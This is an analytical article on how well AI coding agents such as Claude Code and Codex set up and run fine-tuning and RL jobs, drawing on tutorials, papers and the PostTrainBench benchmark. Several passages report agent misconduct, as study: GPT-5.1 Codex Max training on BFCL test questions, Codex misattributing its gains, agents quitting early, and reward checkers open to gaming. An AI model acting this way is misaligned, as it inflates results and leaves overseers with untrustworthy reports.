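The package fills in preset settings, turns on Trackio and uploads the result. Claude is more useful when the data has the wrong columns or the job crashes. The tutorial includes suggested fixes for these problems but no example of a job that failed and recovered.

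### Codex, 11 December

Hugging Face's *Codex is Open Sourcing AI models* (2025) has the more ambitious aim of letting engineers hand over an experiment and read the report afterwards. The prompt asks Codex to improve a model's coding with SFT on the same Codeforces dataset, maintain a report and evaluate on HumanEval. The printed prompt seems to be missing the model's name ("improve code solving abilities on using SFT"). Codex trained Qwen3-0.6B, the model in the tutorial's other examples.

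Codex began by writing a plan into the report file. It proposed one pass through the data on an a10g-small with a two-hour limit, and three passes if the first check went well. After 10 minutes and 38 seconds of work it announced that two jobs were live. The first was the training job, whose settings differed from the plan:

| Setting | Codex's plan | The job it launched |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | a10g-small | a10g-large |
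| Learning rate | 0.00005 | 0.00002 |
| Length | 1 epoch | 1,000 steps of 8 examples |
| Data held back to check the loss | 5% | 2% |

A thousand steps of eight examples each cover at most 8,000 examples. Codex used LoRA and took the examples from the `solutions_py_decontaminated` part of the dataset, whose name suggests Python solutions that don't overlap with test problems.

The second job tested the untrained model on HumanEval, which provided the baseline that the Claude Code tutorial lacked. Codex then offered to fetch logs on request and gave the user a command for evaluating the trained model once it had been uploaded. The user still had to run that command or ask Codex to run it. According to the last table in the Codex tutorial, the trained model solved 34.2% of the problems and the untrained model solved 30.6%.

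In its tutorial, Hugging Face writes that Codex selects t4-small, and it repeats the $0.30 approval summary from a week earlier, but Codex's messages and report mention only A10G machines. Two passages in the early skill may explain the mismatch. One recommends t4-small for demonstrations with 50 to 100 examples and larger cards for datasets of a thousand or more. The other is the sample script, which requests an a10g-large and applies LoRA, as Codex did. The $0.30 can't be the price of this run, because two hours on an A10G would cost $7 to $10 at the skill's rates.

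### Did the Codex run really happen?

Some of the output is clearly made up for the tutorial. When the user asks for a check of the Codeforces dataset, the printed reply is about a dataset named `my-org/conversation-data`. Hugging Face also gives an example prompt that renames columns backwards, from the names DPO needs to names it can't use.

The jobs look real. Their IDs are 24 hexadecimal digits long, like the record IDs in a MongoDB database, whose first eight digits encode the creation time. If the job IDs use that format, the training job was created at 13:42:06 UTC on 9 December and the baseline test at 13:47:15. Codex's report gives the baseline test a time of 13:47:47, about half a minute later. An invented ID would be very unlikely to match the reported time so closely.

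The final score is harder to check. In the last table, the links to the logs are placeholders such as `<link to evaluation job>`, and the trained model has the same timestamp as the baseline. The baseline is 30.4% in one table and 30.6% in another. The link to the training charts leads to a run with a different name and a timestamp of 17:58:06, more than four hours after the first job. Hugging Face apparently put the tutorial together from several sessions on the same day. A listing on the model-hosting site Featherless, *burtenshaw/qwen3-0.6b-codeforces-sft-merged*, shows that the same account published a fine-tuned model of this kind, but its name differs from the one in the tutorial and its description gives no scores.

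Even if the 34.2% is accurate, it is weak evidence that training helped. HumanEval has 164 problems, so the gain amounts to about six more correct answers. If each model tried each problem once and the scores are independent, the difference has a standard error of about five percentage points, larger than the gain. Hugging Face also describes choosing the best of several saved versions by their evaluation scores. The training job saved five versions, one every 200 steps, and choosing the best by its HumanEval score would inflate the result somewhat by chance.

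The person who supplied the dataset already had evidence that it could improve coding. Plushcap's *Codex is Open Sourcing AI models*, a catalogue entry for the tutorial, lists Ben Burtenshaw and Shaun Smith as the tutorial's writers, and the jobs ran under the account `burtenshaw`. That account had earlier published a version of Google's Gemma 3 12B trained on the same dataset. *Model Card for burtenshaw/GemmaCoder-3-12B* reports that the model's score rose from 21.9% to 32.9% on LiveCodeBench, a coding test, but fell from 69.5% to 61.0% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The Codex prompt specified only HumanEval, which would not have revealed a similar loss.

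### What other users reported

The skill spread quickly. Hugging Face (2025) launched its skills library with a community hackathon whose third-week task was SFT. The plugin's page in Anthropic's directory, *Hugging Face Skills*, later showed 34,575 installs. That count doesn't measure training runs, though, and few of the published accounts include before-and-after scores. Hugging Face has also renamed the skill more than once, and readers of the December tutorial complained that its links and names no longer worked.

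Unsloth's *Deploying LLMs with Hugging Face Jobs* is a guide from a company that makes software for faster fine-tuning. Its sample prompt is even more specific than Hugging Face's, naming the model (LFM2.5-1.2B-Instruct, from the company Liquid AI), the dataset, the training library and the service. The agent adapts an example script from the skill and submits it. Unsloth advises users to name the model and dataset exactly, and to mention Unsloth if they want it, because otherwise the agent will choose the library itself. The guide includes no results. It lists a t4-small at about $0.40 an hour, roughly half the price in the early skill. If the lower price is right, the 20-minute job would cost about 13 cents, and an agent that relied on the skill's table would overestimate the cost.

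In *How We Use Claude Code Skills to Run 1,000+ ML Experiments* (2025), the AI company Sionic AI described a different use of skills. Its researchers train models on the company's own GPUs and use skills to record what they learn, so that colleagues don't repeat failed experiments. At the end of a session, the researcher types `/retrospective`, and Claude writes up what worked and what failed as a new skill. A colleague can review the skill before it enters the shared collection. At the start of the next experiment, `/advise` makes Claude search that collection.

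In Sionic AI's worked example, a researcher wanted to know how small a model could be and still learn to add whole numbers. These models started from scratch, so this was not fine-tuning. Claude wrote a training program of about 700 lines and started four runs, which all crashed with the same error. The fault lay in the part of Claude's program that tells the model the position of each token. Claude found it in the logs, fixed it and ran the experiments again:

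| Parameters | Sums exactly right |
|---|---|
| 3.18 million | about 91% |
| 1.4 million | 79% |
| 253,000 | 38% |
| 77,000 | near 0% |

Before training, Claude had written down criteria for success, with a realistic outcome of 95% accuracy with 2 to 3 million parameters. Even the largest model fell short of that. Sionic AI's title refers to a thousand experiments a day. The company credits that rate to scheduling software that packs jobs onto its GPUs, but it gives no results from a day on that scale. Before Claude starts, the Sionic AI researcher who wrote the piece usually spends hours reading earlier work with the help of several AI models, then condenses about 20 pages of notes into a file that sets out the hypotheses, settings to try, budget and definition of success.

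A shared skill can also spread a mistake. One of Sionic AI's skills covers GRPO on a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, with one server generating answers while other GPUs do the training. The training software hit an error when it tried to send the updated weights to the server, which couldn't accept them. The skill's fix is a mandatory setting that skips the transfer. Unless something else copies the weights across, the server will keep answering with the original model for the whole run, the same fault as the stale snapshot on Tinker. Sionic AI's log shows that training started normally after the fix, but includes no scores that could reveal the problem.

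### Who made each decision

| Decision | Claude Code, 4 December | Codex, 11 December |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Goal and measure | person set a goal but no measure | person set both |
| 2. Base model | person | probably the person |
| 3. Data | person | person chose the dataset, Codex the part to use |
| 4. Method | Claude chose SFT, with guidance from the skill | person chose SFT; Codex used LoRA, as in the skill's sample script |
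| 5. Hardware and hyperparameters | GPU from the skill's table; hyperparameters not shown | Codex, partly from the skill |
| 6. Running and repairing | Claude submitted the job and Hugging Face Jobs ran it | Codex submitted two jobs and Hugging Face Jobs ran them |
| 7. Evaluation | nobody | person chose HumanEval; Codex set up the baseline test |
| 8. Accepting or stopping | person approved the job; nobody judged the model | nobody, as far as the tutorial shows |

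In the Claude Code tutorial, the agent's main independent choice was to use SFT, though the skill lists SFT as the standard method for instruction tuning. Otherwise, Claude turned a one-sentence request into a job that Hugging Face had largely specified in advance. Codex had more to decide. It chose which part of the dataset to use, set the learning rate and length of training, and changed its plan before launch. Hugging Face doesn't report Codex's reasons for those changes, and we can't tell whether the changes were good from a single pair of scores six problems apart.

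## Can agents set up and run reinforcement learning?

In both Hugging Face tutorials, the agent used SFT on a prepared dataset. RL on a new task also requires someone to write an environment. In 2026, several groups gave this work to agents. The agents could install the software, write environments and keep runs going, but there is less evidence that their RL runs produced better models.

### Why RL is harder to hand over

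A person can check an SFT dataset by reading some of it, because the model will learn to write text like the examples. An RL environment is a program whose faults often show up only after a model starts training on it.

The answer to the pencil problem is 31. Suppose an agent writes a checker that searches the whole reply for "31" instead of comparing only the final number. A reply that lists every number from 1 to 50 then gets full marks. If the model produces such a reply during training, GRPO makes similar replies more likely, and the average reward rises as it would if the model were learning arithmetic. Someone has to read the replies or test the model with a different checker to notice the fault.

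Other faults leave the reward curve flat. *ModHarness-RL* (2026) reports an experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on ALFWorld, a set of text games about household tasks. The model won none of the training games before RL, so GRPO had nothing to learn from. An agent in this situation has to find easier tasks, give credit for partial success or change the method.

The infrastructure around the scoring rule can also fail. When the task is to write software, the reward comes from running the model's code, and *LEGO-RL* (2026) describes that reward as "only as trustworthy as the sandbox and the verifier". The sandbox is the isolated machine that runs the code, and the verifier is the program that tests it. If the sandbox crashes while running a correct solution and the system records a zero, training makes that solution less likely.

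### Codex and the star-counting task

NVIDIA's *How to Run an Autoresearch Workflow with RL Agent Skills* describes three jobs the company gave to Codex, running GPT-5.5: setting up NVIDIA's RL software, training a model on a new task, and implementing an RL algorithm from a paper. Codex worked on a rented machine with one L40S, a data-centre GPU with 48 GB of memory, and used two of NVIDIA's open-source libraries, NeMo RL for training and NeMo Gym for environments.

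NVIDIA also gave Codex three skills. One covers using the rented machine, such as where to put large files and how to handle passwords. Another keeps a record of the goal, decisions and progress so that Codex can resume work after a lost connection. The third, autoresearch, sets out how to run experiments. Codex has to measure the untrained model, create a separate code branch for each hypothesis, log every attempt, follow the stopping rules and summarise the results for a person.

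The third skill takes its name from a project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. In his version, according to programmerraja's *Autoresearch*, a guide to the code, a person writes instructions in `program.md`, and the agent edits only `train.py`, which trains a small language model from scratch. Each training run lasts five minutes. If the new model predicts unseen text better than the previous best, the agent keeps the change, and otherwise it reverts it. This allows about twelve experiments an hour, or a hundred overnight. The score is in bits per byte, where lower is better, and a model that gave every byte a probability of one half would score 1. The agent doesn't design an environment or reward, because the measure is fixed before it starts.

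NVIDIA's first prompt asked Codex for a "smoke test", a very short training run that shows whether the parts work together. Codex had to fetch missing pieces of NeMo RL, download Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct (a small model that takes images and text), move large files to the right disk and fix errors until one RL training step finished. NVIDIA puts the time for this at 40 minutes to an hour.

The person next prompted Codex to build an environment called "star count", using NVIDIA's existing circle-clicking environment as a reference. The model sees a canvas with stars of several colours and has to count the stars of each colour. The person asked for examples, which let them look at the pictures before training started. In a third prompt, they named the model, the environment and SFT as the method, asked for a baseline measurement first, and set a five-hour limit.

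The person specified SFT because, in an earlier session, GRPO had failed to improve the model's accuracy on this task and Codex had proposed SFT. NVIDIA doesn't publish the settings or logs of that session. The task may not have suited GRPO, or Codex may have run it badly; NVIDIA mentions elsewhere in the guide that Codex sometimes trains with too few steps or too small a batch for the model to learn anything. The task's difficulty doesn't obviously explain the failure, because the untrained model's average reward, which includes partial credit, was 0.71, within the 10% to 80% range that Prime Intellect recommends for RL.

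SFT had a clear advantage here because the environment draws the stars itself, so it can supply as many correctly labeled examples as Codex needs. RL is most useful when such examples aren't available.

Codex trained a LoRA adapter and tested each version on the same 64 held-out pictures:

| Version | Training examples | Steps | Fully correct, of 64 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | none | none | 16 | 25.0% |
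| First short run | not reported | not reported | 50 | 78.1% |
| Larger run | 2,048 | 160 | 61 | 95.3% |
| Best run | 4,096 | 320 | 62 | 96.9% |

The trained model answered 62 of 64 questions correctly, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 89% to 99% for its true accuracy. The interval for the untrained model is about 16% to 37%, so the training clearly worked. The scores of the last two runs differ by only one picture, which is not evidence that doubling the data helped.

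In its report, Codex wrongly credits "the main gains" to the increase in data and training steps. The first short run had already added 34 of the 46 extra correct answers. Codex also says that the remaining errors were off-by-one counts of individual colours. The average reward supports this, since the two wrong answers together lost only half a point out of a possible two.

Codex reached the best result in less than one of its five hours. Codex's program generated both the training and test images, so the score shows only that the model can count stars in images from that program. NVIDIA reports no test on other images.

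### Implementing an algorithm from a paper

NVIDIA's last job did involve RL. The person gave Codex a link to the paper *LLMs Can Learn to Reason via Off-Policy RL* and asked it to plan, write, test and document an implementation, then spend up to ten hours using it to train Qwen3-1.7B on DAPO-math-17K, a set of math problems.

In the RL loops described so far, the program that generates answers regularly loads the newest weights, because the standard methods work best when the answers come from something close to the current model. OAPL, the algorithm in the paper, lets that program keep old weights for much longer, and its loss accounts for the answers coming from an older version of the model. Accidentally sampling from old weights is a bug on Tinker, but OAPL does it by design, so Codex had to change both the loss and the timing of the training and generating programs.

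NVIDIA's chart compares OAPL with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. OAPL reached higher accuracy in fewer training steps, as the paper had claimed, but its answers used far more tokens. Longer answers take more GPU time per step, so the chart doesn't show that OAPL used less GPU time overall. It also covers only one model and one dataset.

The result is some evidence that Codex implemented the algorithm correctly, since a badly broken loss would be unlikely to beat DAPO. The unit tests are weaker evidence because Codex also wrote them, so a misreading of the paper could appear in both the code and the tests. NVIDIA suggests having Codex implement the algorithm twice on separate branches and compare the two, or asking a different agent to review the work. It also considers its own single prompt too ambitious for normal use, and advises people to review the plan first, then approve the coding and testing,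 and only then start a long training run.

Codex had an easier starting point here than in the star-counting task. The problems already existed and a program could check their answers, so nobody needed to design a reward.

### Agents that improve an existing RL run

Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *EvoTrainer*, give the most detailed account of an agent designing rewards. Most of them work at Alibaba. People first chose the task and the benchmark, supplied the data and the machines, and wrote some initial instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then wrote a first working version of the training program and went through repeated cycles:

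1. Claude reads the scores, the logs and the model's answers from the last run.
2. It works out what went wrong, and writes new analysis scripts if the existing ones can't explain the result.
3. It proposes changes, normally one at a time, each in its own copy of the code.
4. A person approves the training runs.
5. Claude recommends which version to keep, and a person confirms the choice.

In the hardest of the three tests, a model had to repair real software projects, and hidden tests decided whether each repair worked. Claude's final reward had four parts:

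reward = 1.0 × passes the hidden tests + 0.1 × follows instructions + 0.1 × searches before editing + 0.15 × tests after editing

The last two weights were originally both 0.1, which caused ties. If two attempts failed the hidden tests, but one had searched before editing and the other had tested afterwards, each earned 0.1 and GRPO treated them the same. Chen and colleagues found such ties in a substantial share of attempts, and raising the last weight to 0.15 broke these ties.

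Small bonuses can have large effects in GRPO because the formula divides by the group's standard deviation. If all four attempts in a group fail the hidden tests and score 0.1, 0.1, 0.15 and 0.15, their advantages are −1, −1, +1 and +1, the same as in the pencil problem with two right and two wrong answers. The model learns from this group to test its edits, whether or not the edits are correct. Chen and colleagues also drop groups in which every reward is equal and suppress groups that carry little information, which may remove some of these cases.

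The agent's trained model passed the hidden tests in 38.16% of valid attempts, compared with 30.19% for the untrained model and 33.77% for a version trained with the best RL recipe that people had designed. The test set had 77 tasks with eight attempts at each. If all 616 attempts were independent, the 4.39-point gain over the human recipe would have a standard error of about 2.7 points. Chen and colleagues used a single random seed, and their own team had designed the human recipe. The agent was probably at least as good as that team at this task, but the margin is uncertain.

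They also report that Claude's analysis scripts caught versions with invalid high scores before further training built on them. A loop like Karpathy's, which keeps every change that raises the score, would have accepted them.

In *The Agentic Scientist* (2026), coding agents also started from a working GRPO pipeline, which trains a Qwen2.5 mathematics model on the MATH competition problems. They improved it by combining techniques from recent research and tuning the hyperparameters, without access to the test set during the search. The problems and the method came from an earlier study, so the agents had less to invent than Claude did.

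Salesforce AI Research's *SFR-VibeTrain* is an agent that users talk to in Slack. In one demonstration, the user has a badly behaved customer-retention chatbot and no training data. VibeTrain invents customer scenarios, builds a simulated customer and a judge to score the conversations, and runs RL. The user approves expensive steps such as launching the job. Salesforce AI Research publishes no scores, so the demonstration doesn't show that the chatbot got better. Scores from the simulator would also be hard to interpret, because the simulated customers might be easier to please than real ones.

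### An agent trained to write training plans

Codex and Claude kept the same weights throughout these experiments. In July 2026 the software engineer Dan Austin (Danau5tin) released *ai-trains-ai*, the code repository for a project that trains the agent too. Its one-line description is "RL-training an AI agent to RL-train AI agents".

The agent is based on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model from Alibaba, and each round has five steps:

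1. The agent receives a description of a task for a small model, such as handling queries that take several steps. It writes a complete training plan: the practice problems, the tools, the training reward, the choice of small model (Qwen3-0.6B or Qwen3-1.7B) and the hyperparameters.
2. An automatic check confirms that the plan can run.
3. Prime Intellect's prime-rl trains the small model with GRPO on rented GPUs.
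4. A hidden test, which Austin's project supplies, scores the small model.
5. The result becomes the agent's own reward, and a GRPO update makes plans like the successful ones more likely.

The agent gets one training run per plan and never sees how it went, so it can't correct a mistake the way the Gemma agent did. It improves only through weight updates between rounds. Step 4 also protects against the kind of fault in the "31" checker. If the agent writes a faulty training reward, the small model may do well on that reward but badly on the hidden test, in which case the agent gets little reward.

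Austin trained the agent's weights through Tinker, but the agent only wrote plans for prime-rl. Few public records show whether agents launch RL runs on hosted services themselves. For example, MPost's *Prime Intellect Lab Goes Live As General Availability Platform For End-To-End Training* reports more than 10,000 training runs during Lab's beta phase but doesn't separate those launched by agents from those launched by people.

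*AI Trains AI* (2026), a commentary on the project, gives the weights in the agent's reward:

reward = 0.35 × validation efficiency + 0.60 × job quality + 0.05 × training speed

Validation efficiency concerns getting plans through the automatic check. Job quality combines the small model's score on the hidden test with its improvement over the better of the two untrained models. If each part runs from 0 to 1, a plan that passes the check and trains quickly but doesn't improve the model can still score up to 0.40.

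Over 54 rounds and about 1,750 training jobs, the average reward rose from about zero to a peak of 0.627, then ended at 0.549. *AI Trains AI* attributes the early gains mostly to plans running at all. The trained models improved only in the later rounds, when job quality rose from about 0.30 to 0.41. By the weights above, that improvement adds 0.07 to the reward. Even at a job quality of 0.41, only about 0.25 of the 0.627 would come from the quality of the small models.

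The share of the agent's jobs that used the larger model also rose, from 42% to 95%. The agent could look up both models' untrained scores, and the reward gave it a strong reason to choose the larger one. Improvement is measured from the better untrained model's score, so a plan that uses a weaker model has to make up the difference before any improvement counts. The share of plans that set prime-rl's more detailed options, such as the optimizer or the loss, rose from 21% to about 78%. Austin didn't test which of these settings helped.

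To test whether the agent had learned anything general, Austin never trained it on one type of task, sorting incident reports by urgency. The agent's average reward on this task rose from 0.399 before training to 0.438 and then 0.545 at round 34, but fell to 0.492 at round 54. In *ai-trains-ai trainer agent*, the description published with the trained weights, Danau5tin calls the direction of the change solid but the individual averages noisy.

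Even the direction of the change is doubtful, because each average comes from only ten attempts. If individual rewards varied by about 0.25, which is plausible when some plans fail outright, the rise from 0.399 to 0.545 would have a standard error of about 0.11. Austin published the weights from round 34 because they did best on this task, so the 0.545 partly reflects luck. The reward also includes credit for plans that pass the check, so some of the rise may come from fewer invalid plans rather than better-trained models.

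An earlier version of the project had a scoring bug. Part of the score, with a weight of 0.4, depended on whether the small model used its tools. The code that detected tool use looked for the tool's name in `.function.name`, but the real records kept it in `.name`. The tests missed the error because their sample records were structured differently from the real ones. The detector therefore never registered a tool call, so no plan could earn that part of the score, however well it taught the model to use tools.

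The agent's reward still went up because the agent could improve on the rest of the score. A person looking at the reward curve would have seen a successful run. After finding the bug, Austin threw away the trained weights, redesigned the tasks and the scoring, and started again. The 54 rounds described above come from the new run. *AI Trains AI* reports that Anthropic's model Fable 5 wrote all of the project's code, so an AI system probably wrote the faulty detector.

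*RL Training for LLM Agents on Live Task Improvement Loops* trains a Qwen3-14B agent on Karpathy's task. The agent edits the training program, and its reward depends on the resulting bits per byte. After 495 steps of RL, it settled at about 1.025 bits per byte. The task comes with its own metric, so this agent, like the one in ai-trains-ai, did not choose how its work was scored.

### Who made each decision

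| Decision | Star counting | Algorithm from a paper | ai-trains-ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Goal and measure | person asked for high accuracy; Codex wrote the scoring | person | Austin |
| 2. Base model | person | person | agent, from two that Austin allowed |
| 3. Data | person described the task; Codex wrote the program that makes the pictures | person chose the dataset | agent wrote the practice problems and the training reward |
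| 4. Method | Codex proposed SFT and the person put it in the prompt | person chose OAPL; Codex implemented it | Austin chose GRPO; agent could pick a variant |
| 5. Hardware and hyperparameters | person chose the GPU; Codex set the amount of data and training | person chose the GPU; settings not reported | Austin supplied the GPUs; agent set hyperparameters or kept the defaults |
| 6. Running and repairing | Codex, with rules from the skills | Codex, with rules from the skills | prime-rl ran the jobs; agent could not repair them |
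| 7. Evaluation | person required a baseline; Codex set up the 64-picture test | Codex wrote the unit tests; NVIDIA doesn't say who chose the comparison with DAPO | Austin's hidden test |
| 8. Accepting or stopping | person set a five-hour limit; Codex picked the best version | person set a ten-hour limit | Austin scrapped the first version and chose which weights to publish |

The fourth decision in the star-counting task, to use SFT, was Codex's suggestion after the GRPO session failed. The person accepted the suggestion and started a new session around it, so the final prompt alone makes it look as if the person chose SFT and Codex carried it out. In the paper task, the person chose OAPL before Codex began, so the run doesn't show whether Codex would have chosen it, or any other RL method, on its own.

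## How well do agents train a model when left alone for ten hours?

Most of the runs described so far come from companies that chose the task, wrote the prompt and published one success. PostTrainBench, which Rank and colleagues released in March 2026, is a fairer test because it gives every agent the same 28 tasks and lets the agent choose the data and training method. The Gemma run in which Opus 4.5 ran out of time was an attempt at one of these tasks.

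### What the agent gets

Each task pairs one of four base models with one of seven tests. The base models are Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B from Alibaba, SmolLM3-3B from Hugging Face and Gemma-3-4B from Google. The agent has ten hours and one H100 to raise the model's score as far as it can. It has full internet access, a script that runs the test, another that shows the time left, and a machine with the usual training packages installed. It gets no starter code, training data or suggested settings.

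The prompt tells the agent that "There will be no user interaction" and that it must never ask for feedback. The agent may not train on the test's questions or answers, alter the test script, or fine-tune any model except the assigned one.

The agent gets a preselected rented GPU, with no service to write the training loop or recover from crashes and no skill that recommends sensible learning rates. The scores therefore show what an agent can do without that help. The same agent might do better on Tinker or with Hugging Face's skill.

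Rank and colleagues estimate the GPU cost at up to $30 per task, or $840 for all 28. The fees for the agent's own model ranged from under $35 for GPT-5.2 to about $910 for Qwen3 Max, apparently for a full set of tasks.

### How the score works

Rank and colleagues average an agent's results on each test across the four base models, then combine the seven averages into one number. The weight of each test depends on the gap between the untrained models and the versions that their developers instruction-tuned:

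```
gap = instruction-tuned score − untrained score
weight = (1 / gap) / (sum of 1 / gap over all seven tests)
```

| Test | Task | Untrained | Instruction-tuned | Gap | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | competition mathematics | 1.7 | 29.2 | 27.5 | 22.7% |
| GPQA | graduate-level science questions | 8.5 | 36.2 | 27.7 | 22.5% |
| HealthBench-Easy | conversations about health | 9.5 | 43.3 | 33.8 | 18.4% |
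| HumanEval | completing Python functions | 12.8 | 71.5 | 58.7 | 10.6% |
| GSM8K | school arithmetic problems | 20.4 | 87.0 | 66.6 | 9.4% |
| ArenaHard-Writing | creative writing | 1.3 | 70.2 | 68.9 | 9.0% |
| BFCL | calling a function with the right arguments | 1.5 | 85.0 | 83.5 | 7.5% |

One point on AIME counts about as much as three points on BFCL. But each test's weight is inversely proportional to its gap, so closing the whole gap on any test adds about 6.2 points to the overall score. The overall score is therefore the untrained models' score of 7.5 plus 43.6 times the average share of the gap that the agent closed. An agent that scores 23.2 has closed 36% of the gap on average.

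Rank and colleagues describe this as giving more weight to harder tests, but it also gives a lot of weight to small ones. AIME 2025 has 30 questions and accounts for more than a fifth of the score, so a few lucky answers matter. The untrained models score 8.5% on GPQA, below the 25% expected from random guessing, because they often fail to answer in the required format. An agent that taught all four models to pick a valid option at random would gain 3.7 of the 6.2 points available on GPQA without teaching them any science.

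The rules also let the agent run the test while it works, so it can pick the version of its model that does best on the same questions that will decide its final score. Which version does best will depend partly on luck.

### Where the ten hours went in the Gemma run

Opus 4.5 spent 9 hours and 20 minutes trying to improve Gemma-3-4B on HumanEval. Rank and colleagues published a condensed trace of the run, with enough clock readings to reconstruct most of the schedule.

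The agent spent about 20 minutes on preparation, including a web search for Magicoder's OSS-Instruct, a public collection of programming problems with solutions. The agent's contamination filter checked only for HumanEval's function names, so it would miss a test problem copied under a different name.

The oversized first training run took the next 5 hours and 43 minutes. The agent had asked for two passes through the data, and the progress bar showed 25,398 steps, which works out to 16 examples a step. The command timed out at step 9,646, leaving the agent 3 hours and 57 minutes.

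After the first run, the agent made a single pass through 20,000 examples, which would have taken about 45 minutes at the first run's speed. The last run made two passes through 30,000 examples and brought the score to 37.3%, measured on 150 of HumanEval's 164 problems. The trace shows 48 minutes left just before the last training command. But the last run would have taken more than two hours at the first run's speed, so the agent probably checked the clock after that run had finished.

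The abandoned run had processed about 154,000 examples, over two and a half times as many as the run that produced the final model. A checkpoint from that run might have been the best model the agent trained, but the trace doesn't show whether the script saved one, and the agent started the next run on a smaller dataset without mentioning a checkpoint. Opus 4.5 lost more than half its budget because it waited for the command to end instead of checking the progress bar.

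The training still produced a large improvement. *TrainExplorer* (2026), a paper on a system for automated post-training, breaks down the benchmark's public results by base model. Gemma-3-4B scores 0.6% on HumanEval before post-training, or one problem out of 164, and Google's instruction-tuned version scores 69.5%. Training by Opus 4.5 closed about half of that gap. On the same task, the model averaged 52.1% when trained by the later Opus 4.8 and 50.3% when trained by GPT-5.6 Sol.

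### The launch results

Claude Opus 4.6, running in Claude Code, had the highest overall score at launch, 23.2%. Gemini 3.1 Pro followed with 21.6% and GPT-5.2 with 21.4%. Standard deviations across repeated runs were 1 to 2.5 points, so the order of the three is uncertain. The untrained models scored 7.5% and the instruction-tuned ones 51.1%.

Worked examples in the prompt, without the chat template, helped the untrained models on other tests as well as HumanEval, and raised their overall score from 7.5% to 18.1% with no training at all. The best agent was only about five points better, and all of its lead came from one test:

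| Test | Untrained models with worked examples | Models trained by Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 5.1 | 5.0 |
| GPQA | 22.6 | 25.5 |
| HealthBench-Easy | 19.1 | 18.8 |
| HumanEval | 31.5 | 24.7 |
| GSM8K | 45.0 | 41.0 |
| ArenaHard-Writing | 7.2 | 7.8 |
| BFCL | 1.7 | 75.9 |
| Overall | 18.1 | 23.2 |

The BFCL result adds about 5.5 points to Opus 4.6's overall score, more than its entire lead. Across the other six tests, ten hours of training on an H100 did slightly worse than a better prompt. The comparison is a little unfair to the agent because its models had to answer through the chat template and without examples on every test except GSM8K. But it suggests that much of what the agents taught was how to respond in the expected format. Before training, Qwen3-4B, the strongest base model, solves 36.6% of HumanEval without worked examples and 67.7% with them, so it could already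 do most of the programming.

Rank and colleagues expected this. They predicted that agents would reach about 30% fairly easily by fixing the format with simple SFT, but would probably need harder methods to approach 50%, such as reinforcement learning or distillation, in which a small model learns from a stronger one's answers.

At launch, every agent relied mainly on SFT. Only Claude models used GRPO, always after a round of SFT and with a simple check for the right answer as the reward. Sonnet 4.6 did this in 33% of its tasks and Opus 4.6 in 3%. Rank and colleagues found only one use of DPO. The agents focused on revising their data and settings instead, and Opus 4.6 typically wrote three to eight versions of its training script per task. GPT-5.3 Codex used LoRA in nearly every task, while Gemini 3.1 Pro trained all the weights about two-thirds of the time.

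Many agents also stopped early. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Codex usually finished within two or three hours, although longer runs tended to score higher. Agents limited to one hour scored about 10 to 12%. Opus 4.5 stopped improving after about five hours, while GPT-5.1 Codex Max kept improving up to the ten-hour limit. Rank and colleagues tried a 20-hour limit but dropped it because agents often quit before the tenth hour. They later marked some entries on the public leaderboard as "reprompted", meaning someone had told the agent to continue after it stopped early.

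The weakest agents, GLM-4.7, Qwen3 Max and Kimi K2 Thinking, scored between 7.2% and 7.5%, no better than the untrained models. Many of Qwen3 Max's runs ended within three hours without producing a usable model. Progress among the stronger agents was quick. Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, scored 9.9%, and Opus 4.5, released two months later, scored 17.1%.

### Beating the official model on one test

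In three cases at launch, an agent's model outscored the version that the original developer had instruction-tuned:

| Base model | Test | Agent's model | Developer's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | BFCL | 89% | 67% |
| SmolLM3-3B | BFCL | 91% | 84% |
| Gemma-3-4B | GPQA | 33% | 31% |

The first result, by GPT-5.1 Codex Max, is the most striking because Google's team had far more GPU time and expertise than an agent with ten hours on one GPU. But Google was training a model to hold conversations, write code, answer in many languages and refuse dangerous requests, while the agent only had to teach one skill, in the exact format that the test uses. In the part of BFCL that Rank and colleagues chose, the model sees a request and a description of a function and has to write a correct call to it, a task narrow enough to learn from a few thousand examples.

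Nobody measured how much the agent's model lost in other abilities during training. Burtenshaw's Gemma model got worse at general knowledge after training on Codeforces problems, and a model trained only to call functions could easily lose more. That may not matter to a company that wants a small model for one job, but the result doesn't show that an agent could have produced Google's general-purpose model.

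The 22-point lead on BFCL is too large to be luck, but the two-point lead on GPQA, which Rank and colleagues call substantial, is well within chance. GPQA has 448 questions, so the standard error of the difference is about three points. GPT-5.1 Codex Max also used BFCL's test questions as training data in runs on three of the four base models, so its BFCL scores are reliable only if the benchmark's check for cheating caught every such run.

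### Scores since the launch

In November 2026, *TrainExplorer* listed a score of 36.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex CLI, the highest in that paper for a general coding agent. By the formula above, the agent closed about two-thirds of the gap to the instruction-tuned models, compared with 36% for Opus 4.6 in March. Its models also beat the untrained models given worked examples on all seven tests, which no agent had managed at launch. They averaged 94.4% on BFCL, above the 85.0% of the developers' instruction-tuned models, but only came close on HumanEval (64.0% against 71.5%) and fell far short on AIME (7.5% against 29.2%).

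The score comes from the benchmark's public results, but Rank and colleagues have revised the benchmark since March, releasing version 1.1 in July to make cheating harder and version 1.2 in September. *TrainExplorer* doesn't state which version it used. Gao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo*, label their copy of the leaderboard as version 1.1, and their scores for GPT-5.5, Opus 4.7 and Kimi K3 match those in *TrainExplorer* to the second decimal. So the 36.23% is almost certainly a version 1.1 score too. The two papers give different scores for Opus 4.8 (33.84% and 32.90%), so at least one entry changed or is wrong.

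Version 1.1 keeps the four base models, the seven tests, the single GPU and the ten hours, so its scores are roughly comparable with the launch results, although a submission that scores below the untrained model now gets the untrained model's score. Two agents appear in both sets of results, and their scores changed little. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 21.6% to 22.0%, and GPT-5.4 from 20.2% to 19.0%. The 13-point rise from Opus 4.6 to GPT-5.6 Sol is much larger than either change.

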